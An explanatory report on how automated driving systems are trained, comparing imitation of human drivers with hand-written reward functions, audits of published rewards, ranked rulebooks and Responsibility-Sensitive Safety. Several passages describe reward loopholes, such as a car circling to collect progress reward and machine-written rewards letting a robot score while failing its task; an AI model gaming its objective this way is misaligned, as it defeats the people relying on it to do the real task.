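# Teaching machines to drive by imitation instead of written objectives

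## Driving as a task with many aims, and two ways to teach it

In automated driving, software uses data from cameras and other sensors to control a vehicle's steering, accelerator and brake. Developers can teach the software in two broad ways. They can write a formula that scores driving and have a computer search for behavior with a high score, or they can record people who drive well and train the software to imitate them. The second method is called imitation learning. It has been used for driving since at least 1988, when Dean Pomerleau described ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer a van from human examples.

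The choice matters because driving has several aims at once. A good driver keeps clear of other people, makes progress, obeys the law, gives passengers a smooth ride and does not hold everybody else up. The Stanford engineers Gerdes and Thornton (2016) point out in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* that these aims usually agree. Problems arise when they conflict, and most of these conflicts are small and ordinary.

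### A van in the lane

Suppose a stopped delivery van is blocking one lane of a two-lane street. The center line is solid, and an oncoming car is 150 m away. The driver behind the van has to decide whether to pull out now, let the oncoming car go by first, or wait for the van to move.

Suppose the oncoming car is doing roughly 50 km/h and the driver, starting from a standstill, needs 30 m of road to get around the van and back into the lane. The oncoming car would reach the driver's starting point in about 11 seconds. Gentle acceleration gets the driver past the van in 6 seconds, when the two cars are 37 m apart and a second and a half from meeting. Harder acceleration increases that margin to two seconds but jolts anyone in the back seat.

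| What the driver does | Delay | Time in hand on returning to the lane | Acceleration | Crosses the solid line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulls out now, gently | none | 1.5 s | 1.7 m/s² | yes |
| Pulls out now, briskly | none | 2 s | 2.5 m/s² | yes |
| Lets the oncoming car pass, then goes gently | 11 s | no car to meet | 1.7 m/s² | yes |
| Waits for the van to leave | perhaps minutes | never leaves the lane | none | no |

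The last column depends on the law, which varies and often gives no number. Rule 129 of the British Highway Code, which the bulletin *Lines and lane markings on the road* reproduces, lets a driver cross a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle if necessary, "provided the road is clear". The Iowa Legislature's *Driving on right-hand side of roadway* lets a driver go left of center around an obstruction but requires the driver to yield to any vehicle close enough to be "an immediate hazard". The driver has to judge whether a car 150 m away leaves the road clear or is a hazard. California's *Vehicle Code section 21460* prohibits driving to the left of double solid yellow lines except as the section itself permits.

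Gerdes and Thornton observe that city drivers will cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked vehicle rather than wait for its driver to return, and they conclude that people weigh traffic law against other aims. *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes a split in the industry. Some developers favor "naturalistic driving", in which the car speeds where people speed. The article argues instead that only the need to avoid a collision justifies breaking the traffic code. A car already stopped behind a double-parked van is not at risk of a collision, so on that view it should wait unless the code makes an exception.

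For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists in automated vehicles about a case similar to the van problem. A car taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist moving at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty. From the interviews, the researchers identified thirteen kinds of reason that a car's planning should respond to, including safety, the law, efficiency, comfort, courtesy, fairness and local custom. The specialists put safety first and were flexible about the law. One remarked that a car that had to avoid all risk might never move, and another that needless stops and excessive yielding disrupt traffic and frustrate the drivers behind. Twelve of the 18 were academics, and the researchers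 found many participants through their own networks, so the interviews are better evidence of the range of considerations than of how much weight the public would give to each.

### The vocabulary

Researchers describe problems like this one in a few standard terms. The *state* is the situation at one moment, including the car's own speed and position, the van, the line, and the oncoming car and how fast it is approaching. An *action* is what the driver or the software does in that state, such as turning the wheel or braking. A *policy* is the rule that turns what the car observes into an action. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, and it may give probabilities over actions instead of a single action. A *trajectory* is the ordered record of every state and action that results from following a policy, here from the moment the car stops behind the van until it is back in its lane.

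A *demonstration* is a trajectory recorded from an expert, here usually a human driver, showing what the expert did in each situation. A *reward function* is a written formula that scores each step of behavior. For the van, it might subtract one point for each second of standing still and a great many for a collision. A cost function is a reward function with the sign reversed.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set out how these pieces fit together. Write s for a state, a for an action and R for the reward function. The score of a whole trajectory is the sum of its steps:

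G = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … 

A policy's score is the average of G over the trajectories it produces. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to maximize that score. The result depends on R because, as Knox and colleagues stress, even a perfect optimizer is only as good as the measure it optimizes.

### Writing the objective down

The usual way to fold several aims into one score is a weighted sum:

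U = w₁·safety + w₂·progress + w₃·comfort

Someone has to choose each w, and very different values can look equally reasonable on paper. Suppose safety is minus the probability of a collision, progress is minus the seconds of delay, and w₂ is 1, so that U is measured in seconds. Comfort doesn't affect the choice between pulling out gently now and pulling out gently after the oncoming car has gone, because both feel the same to the passenger. Waiting adds 11 seconds of delay. If w₁ is 10,000, a crash counts the same as just under three hours of delay, and the software waits only if going now raises the probability of a crash by more than about 1 in 900. If w₁ is a million, a crash counts the same as about eleven and a half days of delay, and the threshold falls to about 1 in 90,000.

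Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the terms that researchers use into safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. Most of the work they reviewed simply adds the terms up. Where researchers do use weights, they often tune them by hand, and the review finds no intuitive guide to the right balance. It adds that the best weights may change with the setting or the maneuver, so that a balance which suits a highway merge might serve badly behind a van. (Knox and colleagues checked published reward functions more severely and found faults in nearly all of them.)

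Small changes in the written objective can produce quite different driving. Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car on a two-lane road with a shoulder and an obstacle in its lane. Their cost function penalized straying from the desired path and abrupt steering changes, and they added constraints such as lane boundaries. When they made the boundaries absolute, the car stopped and stayed there, forming a larger obstacle for the traffic behind. When they made the boundaries "soft", so that the car could cross them for a penalty, it drove around the obstacle. It used the opposite lane when the penalty for crossing was low, or the shoulder when the opposite lane was too dangerous. A later Stanford thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, studied the problem with a real test vehicle on an obstructed road with a double yellow line, and the behavior again depended on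 the design choices.

A strict ranking of aims can replace the weights, for instance safety before law and law before comfort. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that such a ranking cannot treat two aims as equally important, and that in the version they reviewed the designers still had to tune a threshold for each aim by hand. The designers therefore had to decide how safe the driving must be before comfort counts.

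### Recording people instead

Drivers get past vans every day without using a formula, and imitation learns from what they do. The developer collects demonstrations, which pair situations with the driver's actions, and trains a policy on them. In behavior cloning, the simplest version, the policy learns to predict the expert's action from the situation. Inverse reinforcement learning first infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, and a policy then optimizes that function.

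With imitation, nobody has to specify how much risk is worth taking to save 11 seconds. The driver who let the oncoming car go by and the driver who pulled out have both already traded delay against risk, whether or not either could state the rate. The developer still influences that trade-off by choosing which drivers to record. Recordings of hurried couriers would teach a different way past the van than recordings of driving instructors.

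### The Pareto front, and who picks the point on it

The driver could also respond to the van by pulling out, losing nerve, braking hard, dropping back and then waiting for the oncoming car anyway. This is riskier and less comfortable than simply waiting, and it saves no time. In optimization terms, waiting *dominates* it. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every aim and strictly better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, so switching from one of them to a policy that does better on one aim means doing worse on another. Pulling out briskly and pulling out gently could both be on the front, since the brisk version leaves a larger margin and the gentle one gives a smoother ride.

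Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2022) explain in *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* why several scores may not be enough to identify a best policy. Any two policies can be compared on a single score, even if they tie, but with several scores one policy can be safer while the other makes more progress. The scores alone therefore give only a partial ordering, and someone has to supply information about priorities to choose between such policies.

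Finding the front is a factual task. The front depends on how cars accelerate and how traffic moves, and *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) notes that it stays the same whatever the decision maker prefers. Engineers can find it, at least approximately. For example, *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) describes truck policies that cover many weightings of safety, time and energy, so the user can choose among them afterwards.

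A weighted sum may not reach the whole front. Suppose each option for a car behind the van is scored out of ten for safety and progress. Waiting for the van to leave gets 10 and 0, pulling out at once gets 0 and 10, and inching past at walking pace gets 4 and 4. None of the three dominates another. Yet with weights that add up to one, inching past always totals 4, while the better of the two extremes totals at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the compromise. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) gives the general result that a linear sum finds only the points of the front that lie on its convex hull, roughly the part that bulges outward, while other ways of combining the scores can recover the rest. A coin toss between the extremes would average 5 on both scores, and Hayes and colleagues confirm that random mixtures can fill such gaps in theory. They also suspect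 that patients would object to a random choice of medicine, and passengers might likewise object to a random choice of when to pull out.

Choosing a point on the front is a value judgment. We can measure how much risk an early start adds, but not how many seconds of the driver's time justify that risk, especially because the person in the oncoming car bears part of the danger and gets none of the benefit. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) offers a harsher case, in which automated driving halves total road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. Many people would call that result unacceptable despite the lower total.

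Even if engineers surveyed people or put everything into money, someone would still have to decide whose preferences to survey, and whether a pedestrian's safety should depend on what anybody would pay for it. Knox and colleagues propose a currency as the unit of reward, which would have the benefit of making the exchange rates between aims visible. They name passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists, nearby residents and society at large as stakeholders, and expect the weight due to each to differ from place to place. Hayes and colleagues object that hand-set weights leave the decision with engineers, "where it does not belong". *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) also describes settings in which the user's preferences never become explicit, so nobody can fix the weights in advance.

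### End-to-end does not mean imitation

An *end-to-end system* is one trained network that turns sensor input into driving actions. In a modular system, one component detects the van and the oncoming car, another plans a path and another turns the path into steering. Both terms describe a system's architecture, while imitation means that the training signal comes from demonstrations instead of a written reward. News coverage and technical writing often confuse end-to-end systems with imitation.

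Whether a driving system is end-to-end is independent of whether it learns by imitation. Abouelazm and colleagues call reinforcement learning one of the dominant approaches in end-to-end driving, so many end-to-end systems learn from the kind of written score that imitation avoids. A modular car can have a planner that learned from recorded drivers how to get past a van, while engineers built its other components separately. So if a company describes its system only as end-to-end, the network may have learned from people, from a reward, or from both in turn.

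### What each kind of evidence can show

Audits of published objectives can find formulas that rank a bad drive above a good one, but they cannot prove that nobody will ever write a sound formula. The argument for learning by imitation has to establish that stronger claim, and it relies on premises about what drivers know but cannot put into words. Theorems give exact results, such as how fast a copying error can grow over a long drive, but their assumptions may not hold in real traffic.

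In a simulator, researchers can send an imitating policy and a reward-trained one past the same van a thousand times and let both crash, but the results hold only as far as the simulated traffic behaves like real traffic. Cars on public roads meet real oncoming drivers, but their developers tend to change sensors, training data and safety software together, so a good record is hard to attribute to imitation. Studies of human drivers and passengers help answer a different question, which is whether people would want a machine to repeat the trade-offs they make when driving.

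## What audits of hand-written driving objectives found

Researchers who train driving policies by reinforcement learning usually publish the reward function, so outsiders can check whether it scores driving sensibly. Knox and colleagues checked the reward functions in 19 publications. They collected every paper on reinforcement learning for driving they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and added several from venues devoted to automated driving. They studied ten closely, and had to ask the authors for missing details on nine of them. Only one paper gave its full reward function along with the length of a time step, the events that end a drive and the discount on later rewards.

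### Why the formula is hard to write

Knox and colleagues give four reasons, starting with the number of attributes. Each attribute needs its own measure, and even progress is hard to measure. If the reward is the fraction of the route covered, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same, on average, as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting out. Knox and colleagues would prefer the taxi that cancels, and most passengers presumably would too. Lawfulness is even harder to measure, because the penalties for breaking traffic law include fines, hours lost to police and courts, and occasionally prison time, and there is no obvious way to convert one into another.

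The objective also has to serve many stakeholders, and there is no rigorous method for judging whether one formula serves them better than another. Designers tend to watch how a trained policy drives and guess which term caused any problems.

The last reason is that most of the value of a drive comes at its end, when the passenger either gets out at the right place or doesn't. If the only reward arrives after twenty minutes, the learning algorithm cannot easily work out which of thousands of actions led to it, so designers are tempted to add smaller rewards along the way for behavior that usually accompanies good driving.

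The audit has eight checks. Failing any of the first four means the reward function has a fault, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | What counts as failing | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewarding a way of driving, with no assurance that this leaves the best policy unchanged | 13 of 19 used shaping, 2 more arguably did |
| Preference order | Scoring a clearly worse drive above a better one | 7 of 9 |
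| Risk tolerance | Accepting more crashes than people would | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | Rewarding bad behavior that a policy can learn | No catastrophic case, one milder one |
| Missing attributes | Leaving out an outcome that people want | Not counted |
| Redundant attributes | Scoring the same outcome twice | Not counted |
| Trial-and-error design | Tuning the reward until the policy drives well | All 8 teams that described their process |
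| Incomplete description | Omitting part of the problem definition | 9 of 10 |

### Reward shaping

Reward shaping means rewarding behavior that is expected to help bring about the desired outcomes, in addition to rewarding the outcomes themselves. Thirteen of the audited formulas clearly used it. Examples include penalties for leaving the lane center, changing lanes or steering away from straight ahead, and bonuses for overtaking. The behavior these terms encourage often goes with good driving, but exceptions are easy to think of. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, also discourages moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

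Some of the penalties would be disastrous for a car behind the delivery van. CIRL, a 2018 system by Liang and colleagues, subtracted 100 points for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian, and another 100 for every tenth of a second in which the car overlapped the opposite lane. One second of overlap therefore carried ten times the penalty for hitting a pedestrian.

Safe shaping does exist. Knox and colleagues recommend methods with a guarantee of *policy invariance*, meaning that the same policies are optimal with the extra reward as without it. The classic method, which Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999, assigns a number Φ to every state and adds this reward at each step:

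F = Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Over a whole drive these rewards cancel, except for the value of Φ at the end minus its value at the start. If every drive starts in the same state and Φ is zero wherever a drive can end, all drives receive the same total. The extra reward can then guide learning without changing which drive scores best. (When later rewards are discounted, the first Φ needs the same discount.)

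Eight of the ten papers in the close study used shaping, and none of them separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed any such guarantee. Two acknowledged using shaping, and only one described a harmful effect. In that paper, Jaritz and colleagues trained a car for a racing game and observed that it missed the best racing line partly because their formula rewarded staying in the middle of the track.

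### A crash against a parked car

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared two drives that are easy to rank. In one, the car drives normally until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. They tested nine of the ten formulas, leaving out one from a task in which collisions were apparently impossible. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score.

The formula that Dosovitskiy and colleagues published in 2017 with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, can score a car that crashes higher than one that stays parked. As Knox and colleagues describe it, the formula gives 1 point per meter of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 2 points for being completely in the opposite lane and 0.00002 points for a collision that wrecks the car. A car that reaches 60 km/h and crashes in the opposite lane halfway along a 1 km route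 scores 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501, while a parked car scores 0.

A bigger collision penalty would only partly help, because the reward for distance keeps accumulating as the car drives. With a penalty of 600, the parked car would score higher than the one that crashes on this route, but on a 2 km route, crashing halfway would again score higher than staying parked.

All seven formulas scored a completed trip higher than a crash (1,003 against 501 in the CARLA case), so a perfect optimizer would finish the trip safely if it could. The fault matters when a safe finish is doubtful, because the formulas score setting off above staying put even if a crash is certain.

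Abouelazm and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a car behind a stationary obstacle. If each moment of waiting carries a penalty, a long enough wait scores worse than hitting the obstacle. Isele and colleagues' 2018 formula for crossing intersections did rank the parked car above the crash. It subtracted 0.05 points per second and 10 points for a collision, so waiting 200 seconds behind a van would lose as many points as driving into it. Their simulated drives lasted at most a minute, so this problem would not have shown up in training.

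### How much risk a formula accepts

The two formulas that passed this test still had to face the next one, which asks how safe driving must be before the formula favors it over staying parked. Suppose a trip succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash halfway. Setting off and staying parked have the same average score when

G(idle) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

Moving the crash terms to the left gives G(idle) − G(crash) = p·[G(success) − G(crash)], and therefore

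p = [G(idle) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)]

This value of p is the *indifference point*. A policy that succeeds more often than this scores better by driving, and one that succeeds less often scores better by staying parked. At the indifference point there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash. The car also covers half a trip before the crash itself, so

km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

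If a formula gives +100 for success, 0 for staying parked and −900 for a crash, driving and staying parked have the same expected score when the probability of success is p = 900/1,000 = 0.9, or nine successes per crash. Although the crash penalty is nine times the reward, on 10 km trips this works out to one crash every 95 km. No human driver with that record would keep a license. If staying parked is also penalized, at −100, p falls to 0.8, or one crash every 45 km.

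If the designer wants no more than one crash per 800,000 km, or 80,000 trip lengths, there must be 79,999.5 successful trips per crash. With a successful trip scored at +100 and staying parked at 0, a crash must score −100 × 79,999.5, or about −8 million.

A penalty of 8 million points per crash looks less strange in dollars. If a completed 10 km trip is worth $10 to everybody concerned, the penalty comes to $800,000. Knox and colleagues report that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Agencies use this figure to put a dollar value on small reductions in the risk of death. Since most crashes kill nobody, $800,000 for an average crash is at least within the range a government might discuss.

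The published formulas were nowhere near this. For Isele and colleagues' formula, Knox and colleagues estimated scores of 0.8 for success, −1 for staying put and −10.1 for a crash. This gives p = 0.835 and, since the task was a turn about 20 m long, one crash every 110 m. The strictest formula came from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system by Cai and colleagues for driving through crowds, with a collision penalty that grew with the square of the car's speed. It scored about −31 for success, −120 for not moving and −2,342 for a crash, which gives p = 0.962 and one crash per kilometer on 40 m trips. (The audit's appendix prints −515.71 for the crash, but its value of p fits the larger penalty.)

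Knox and colleagues compared these thresholds with US crash statistics. All nine formulas allowed more crashes than the researchers estimated for legally drunk drivers aged 16 or 17. The strictest, LeTS-Drive, allowed about 2,000 times as many.

The comparison is rough because the human figures cover crashes reported to the police, whereas a simulator may count every scrape, and because one of the nine formulas was for the racing game. The very short trips also make the distances look worse. But if the same scores applied to 10 km trips, the two thresholds would still be only about 56 km and 256 km, compared with roughly 2,000 km for the drunk teenager. The indifference point is also a minimum standard for driving at all, and a good optimizer would keep reducing crashes beyond it because every crash still lowers the score.

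Lenient collision penalties have a practical advantage. Early in training a policy crashes constantly, so with a severe penalty the algorithm may correctly learn that not moving is best, and then never learn to drive. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that policies trained with a reward that only penalized collisions hardly moved, and that other formulas with large safety penalties produced overly cautious driving. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but answer that the true objective shouldn't depend on how well the policy currently drives. They suggest starting with a reasonably good policy, or training with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

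### Loopholes and tuning by trial and error

A loophole in an objective lets a policy score well while driving badly. In the usual example, a car that earns reward for progress drives in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly without reaching its destination. Knox and colleagues found no loopholes this obvious in the driving papers, and they suspect the designers had already removed them through tuning. All eight teams that described their process had written a weighted sum of terms, trained a policy and watched it drive. They then changed the weights or terms and repeated the process until they were satisfied.

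Tuning the formula this way catches gross errors, but it fits the formula to one learning algorithm, one length of training and one set of test roads, and nobody knows what the formula will reward under other conditions. It also biases comparisons between algorithms toward the one the designer used while tuning. Knox and colleagues do not object to tuning a separate shaping reward, or to correcting the main formula when the designer realizes from a policy's behavior that it measures the wrong thing.

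*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a failure that a designer's tests can miss. The automated car crashed on a nearly empty road with two human-driven cars, a scene that a standard measure of difficulty would rate as easy. In the experiments, a simulated designer corrected the reward after seeing further scenes. The corrections worked better when an algorithm chose scenes for what they would reveal about the reward than when it chose the hardest-looking scenes or random ones.

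Tuning also cannot fix a problem the designer never looks for. Abouelazm and colleagues cite nine publications that left out comfort, so their formulas did not account for how roughly the car drove. Two others penalized hard braking, which could discourage an emergency stop.

### Later reviews and newer formulas

Abouelazm and colleagues' 2024 review found similar weaknesses, though it did not repeat the calculations. The simplest collision term gives the same penalty for a low-speed bump as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Rewards for speed or distance can favor a car going the wrong way. None of the reviewed papers adapted its reward to the driving context, and none strictly enforced the speed limit. The reviewers wanted an automatic way to validate rewards but found only Knox and colleagues' manual checks, some of which they considered impractical in a domain as complex as driving.

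Reward shaping is still in use, though the few papers described here cannot establish how common it is. *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a weighted average of terms for speed, lane position and steering, and replaces it with −10 if there is an accident. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) rewards speed and distance and penalizes any offset from the lane center. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compares a simple reward, covering only collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal, with a more complex one. The collision coefficient is 0.5 in the simple reward and 3 in the complex one, which also has a lane-centering coefficient of 0.0038.

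The choice of reward terms may affect more than the final score. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) compared driving policies with the same network design and training data but different rewards. In 50 recorded traffic scenarios, the reward influenced which parts of the scene the network weighted most, although attention weights are an imperfect guide to how a network makes decisions. The paper also notes that reinforcement learning has achieved expert-level accuracy in simulation, so an imperfect formula can apparently still produce a capable driver.

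Other researchers now have language models write the reward. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposed reward functions for the racing game Gran Turismo 7, a vision-language model compared the resulting driving, and people gave feedback. The best agents were competitive with GT Sophy, a champion-level racing program.

But automated search needs its own measure of success. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025), which generates reward code for road driving, selects the code by how often the car completes its task, so somebody still has to decide what counts as completing it and whether a rough or discourteous drive does. Machine-written rewards also have loopholes. In tests on 20 robot-hand tasks, *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) found that 10.4% of the rewards from one earlier system and 4.7% from another let the robot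 score highly while failing the task.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) addresses the lack of a method for judging rewards by proposing a metric for how closely a reward formula's ranking of behavior matches a stakeholder's. The metric could catch a formula that scores crashing above staying parked, provided that the people consulted report their preferences accurately. It does not settle which stakeholders to consult.

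### Ranking rules instead of weighting them

Designers can avoid some of these problems by ranking their aims. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they used at nuTonomy, a self-driving car developer owned by Aptiv. Each rule in a *rulebook* is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it, with 0 for full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds a car spends above the limit.

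The designer then ranks the rules, but may rank two equally or leave their order unspecified. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. If the ranking is complete, the planner compares outcomes on the top rule and moves down the list only to break ties. No amount of saved time can then make up for a worse result on a higher-ranked safety rule.

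One experiment closely resembles the van problem. The car had to pass a stationary vehicle under two rules, one for leaving enough clearance and one for staying in its lane. The planned path crossed the lane boundary to leave more room when clearance ranked higher, but stayed within the lane and passed closer to the vehicle when lane-keeping did.

The order of the rules can also determine which vehicle the car hits. In another test, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, too close to avoid a collision. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to slow down before impact. When avoiding at-fault collisions ranked higher, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way.

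People still have to rank the rules, decide how to measure each violation, and set weights if they merge rules of equal rank. They also need thresholds. Censi and colleagues' clearance rule includes a minimum distance from the obstacle, although Abouelazm and colleagues describe rulebooks as free of thresholds. Without a minimum, a car whose rulebook ranked clearance above lane-keeping would cross the center line to gain another centimeter. By setting the minimum at, say, one meter, the designer settles much of the trade-off that a weight would otherwise have settled.

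Censi and colleagues suggest learning some of these thresholds from local driving data while keeping the higher-priority safety rules fixed. They reported having about 15 rules in their production code and estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. They think regulators rather than engineers should set the most important priorities, after public debate.

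### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is narrower because it specifies only the distances and reactions that keep a car from causing a crash. Other software handles the rest of driving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving-technology company Mobileye, introduced RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They start from the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and express it mathematically as five common-sense rules, such as not hitting the car in front and not cutting in recklessly.

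No driver can rule out every crash, since a car boxed in on a highway cannot stop its neighbors from swerving into it. RSS therefore assumes reasonable limits on what other drivers will do. For two cars approaching each other in one lane, the minimum safe distance is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/2b₁ + v₂ρ + ½aρ² + (v₂ + aρ)²/2b₂

Here v₁ is the speed of the car in its proper lane, and v₂ is the speed of the car on the wrong side. Both may accelerate at a rate of up to a during a response time ρ, and then brake at b₁ and b₂ until they stop. The formula adds up the distances they cover. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect the car on the wrong side to brake harder.

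When the driver who pulls out gently around the van returns to the lane, the oncoming car is 37 m away and doing 13.9 m/s, and the driver is doing about 10.2 m/s. If ρ is 1 second, a is 2 m/s², and the braking rates are 3 and 4 m/s², the formula gives a safe distance of 87 m, so the driver should have waited. With a half-second response, no acceleration, and hard braking at 6 and 8 m/s², the safe distance falls to 35 m and the maneuver is just acceptable.

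Both cases use the same mathematics with different assumptions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this and want regulators to set the values. They point out that if a car assumed the vehicle ahead could brake infinitely hard, it would have to treat that vehicle as already stationary, and traffic could not flow normally. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes a related point about RSS, that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

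RSS guarantees that there are no collisions if every road user follows its rules and its assumptions hold, which no weighted sum does. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to confirm this for motion along a lane. But Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that the method is more about turning safety into conditions that software can check than about how to drive safely. Once the distance is sufficient, RSS does not determine whether saving 11 seconds justifies jolting the passenger or briefly alarming the oncoming driver. That choice requires another objective or a policy trained by imitation.

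### Research formulas and commercial cars

These findings don't show what formulas commercial cars use, because the audit covered research papers, mostly about simulated driving. The researchers were often just trying to show that a learning algorithm worked at all, and a lenient crash penalty does no physical harm in simulation. nuTonomy described ranked rules for its own system and Mobileye described distance limits for its own, although Censi and colleagues caution that their examples do not exactly match nuTonomy's products.

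A commercial car may also have a separate emergency-braking system that overrides its planner, so a lenient formula doesn't necessarily make the car dangerous. But the audit gives no reason to trust objectives that companies keep private. Their engineers face the same problems with measurement and delayed reward, and may well tune by trial and error too. If a company uses a single score, a regulator could calculate the indifference point from the length of a trip and the scores for success, staying parked and crashing.

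## The argument for learning the trade-offs by watching

Tesla used to build its driving software from separate engineered parts, which were easier to debug. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI team, said in an October talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), that the team moved to a single network partly because "codifying human values is really difficult".

Elluswamy's first example was braking for an obstacle. Braking early makes the trip slow, braking late makes it uncomfortable, and the right compromise depends on speed. In another example, a car entered the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. Designers normally penalize entering that lane, and he said it was hard to write code that weighs the unpleasantness of a puddle against the risk of meeting another car. The view was clear and nothing was coming, so he thought the answer was obvious. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains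 why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes a post in which he described self-driving cars as "constantly subject to mini-trolley problems", after the thought experiment about diverting a runaway trolley toward one person to save several. By training on human data, he wrote, the robots "learn values that are aligned with what humans value".

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

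1. Competent drivers make acceptable trade-offs between safety, progress, comfort and their other aims.
2. They cannot state the weights they use.
3. Their actions reflect those weights anyway.
4. Therefore a machine that reproduces their actions inherits the trade-offs, and nobody has to write them down.

Elluswamy presented this as a case for end-to-end networks, but the argument depends on learning from recordings, whatever the architecture. His evidence was a handful of clips that Tesla selected. In one, the car waited for the last of several chickens to cross the road, and in another it reversed and drove around geese that were standing still. The clips show that the software can behave this way, but not how often it does.

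### Whether anyone can state the weights

Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that people on the street would say they want "collision avoidance" from an autonomous car, although they have many other preferences too. Very cautious cars drive too slowly and brake so often that passengers feel sick. The article adds that when programmers try to list every goal, the list always turns out to be incomplete. Sadigh had often been stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind. (This example may have another explanation. If the software mistook the bag for something solid, the fault was in its perception, and a better objective would not have helped.)

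Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a "Social Intelligence" Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* describes a driver approaching a school at pickup time. The driver notices the children on the sidewalk, the double-parked parents and the impatient drivers nearby, and slows down based on the whole scene as well as the distances. According to the article, drivers are "rarely conscious" of making such judgments, so asking them how much weight they give each factor would reveal little.

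But somebody else may be able to state a weight that drivers cannot, as the US Department of Transportation does with its value for a statistical life. Mobileye claims in *When it comes to AV safety experience counts* to have expressed common-sense notions such as "dangerous situation" in mathematics, meaning the distance rules of RSS. Those rules cover only safety, so the second premise is more convincing for everyday conflicts between comfort, courtesy and progress than for safety limits, where people have already written usable rules. Elluswamy himself claimed only that "you can't write it in code, at least not very well".

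### Common behavior and correct behavior

The best-known objection to the first premise comes from Mobileye, which competes with Tesla. Its chief executive and chief technology officer, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, presented it in 2024 in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*. They wrote that end-to-end learning aims to maximize P(y|x), where x is the video so far and y is the path a human driver would take next. This objective, they argued, favors behavior that is "common & incorrect" over behavior that is "rare & correct". They gave rolling stops, drivers who cut into a line, and reckless drivers as examples.

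Suppose that at a busy exit 70% of drivers cut into the line and 30% wait their turn. An accurate model of these drivers will predict a 70% chance of cutting in. A policy that samples its actions from these probabilities will cut in 70% of the time, as people do. A policy that always picks the most likely action will cut in every time, so it will behave worse than the drivers it learned from.

A developer can respond by removing the rude drivers from the recordings. Tesla already selects its data heavily. Elluswamy described reducing an enormous flow of driving data to the small part that covers the range of situations, while paying attention to quality. But an engineer who filters out drivers who cut in has still written a rule against cutting in and applied it to the data. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz seem to have had this in mind when they wrote that the "glue code", the hand-written code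 that joins a system's learned parts, had merely "shifted to offline".

Filtering out bad driving is still easier than assigning numbers to the trade-offs, because it requires only that someone recognize bad driving. Ranking the recordings can work even better. Scott Niekum's group at the University of Texas at Austin developed an algorithm that looks for what becomes more common as ranked demonstrations get better. Quanta reports that it lets robots perform tasks, including Atari games, far better than the people who demonstrated them. A policy trained only to predict the demonstrators has no comparable way to exceed them. Like filtering, ranking relies on people to judge which driving is better.

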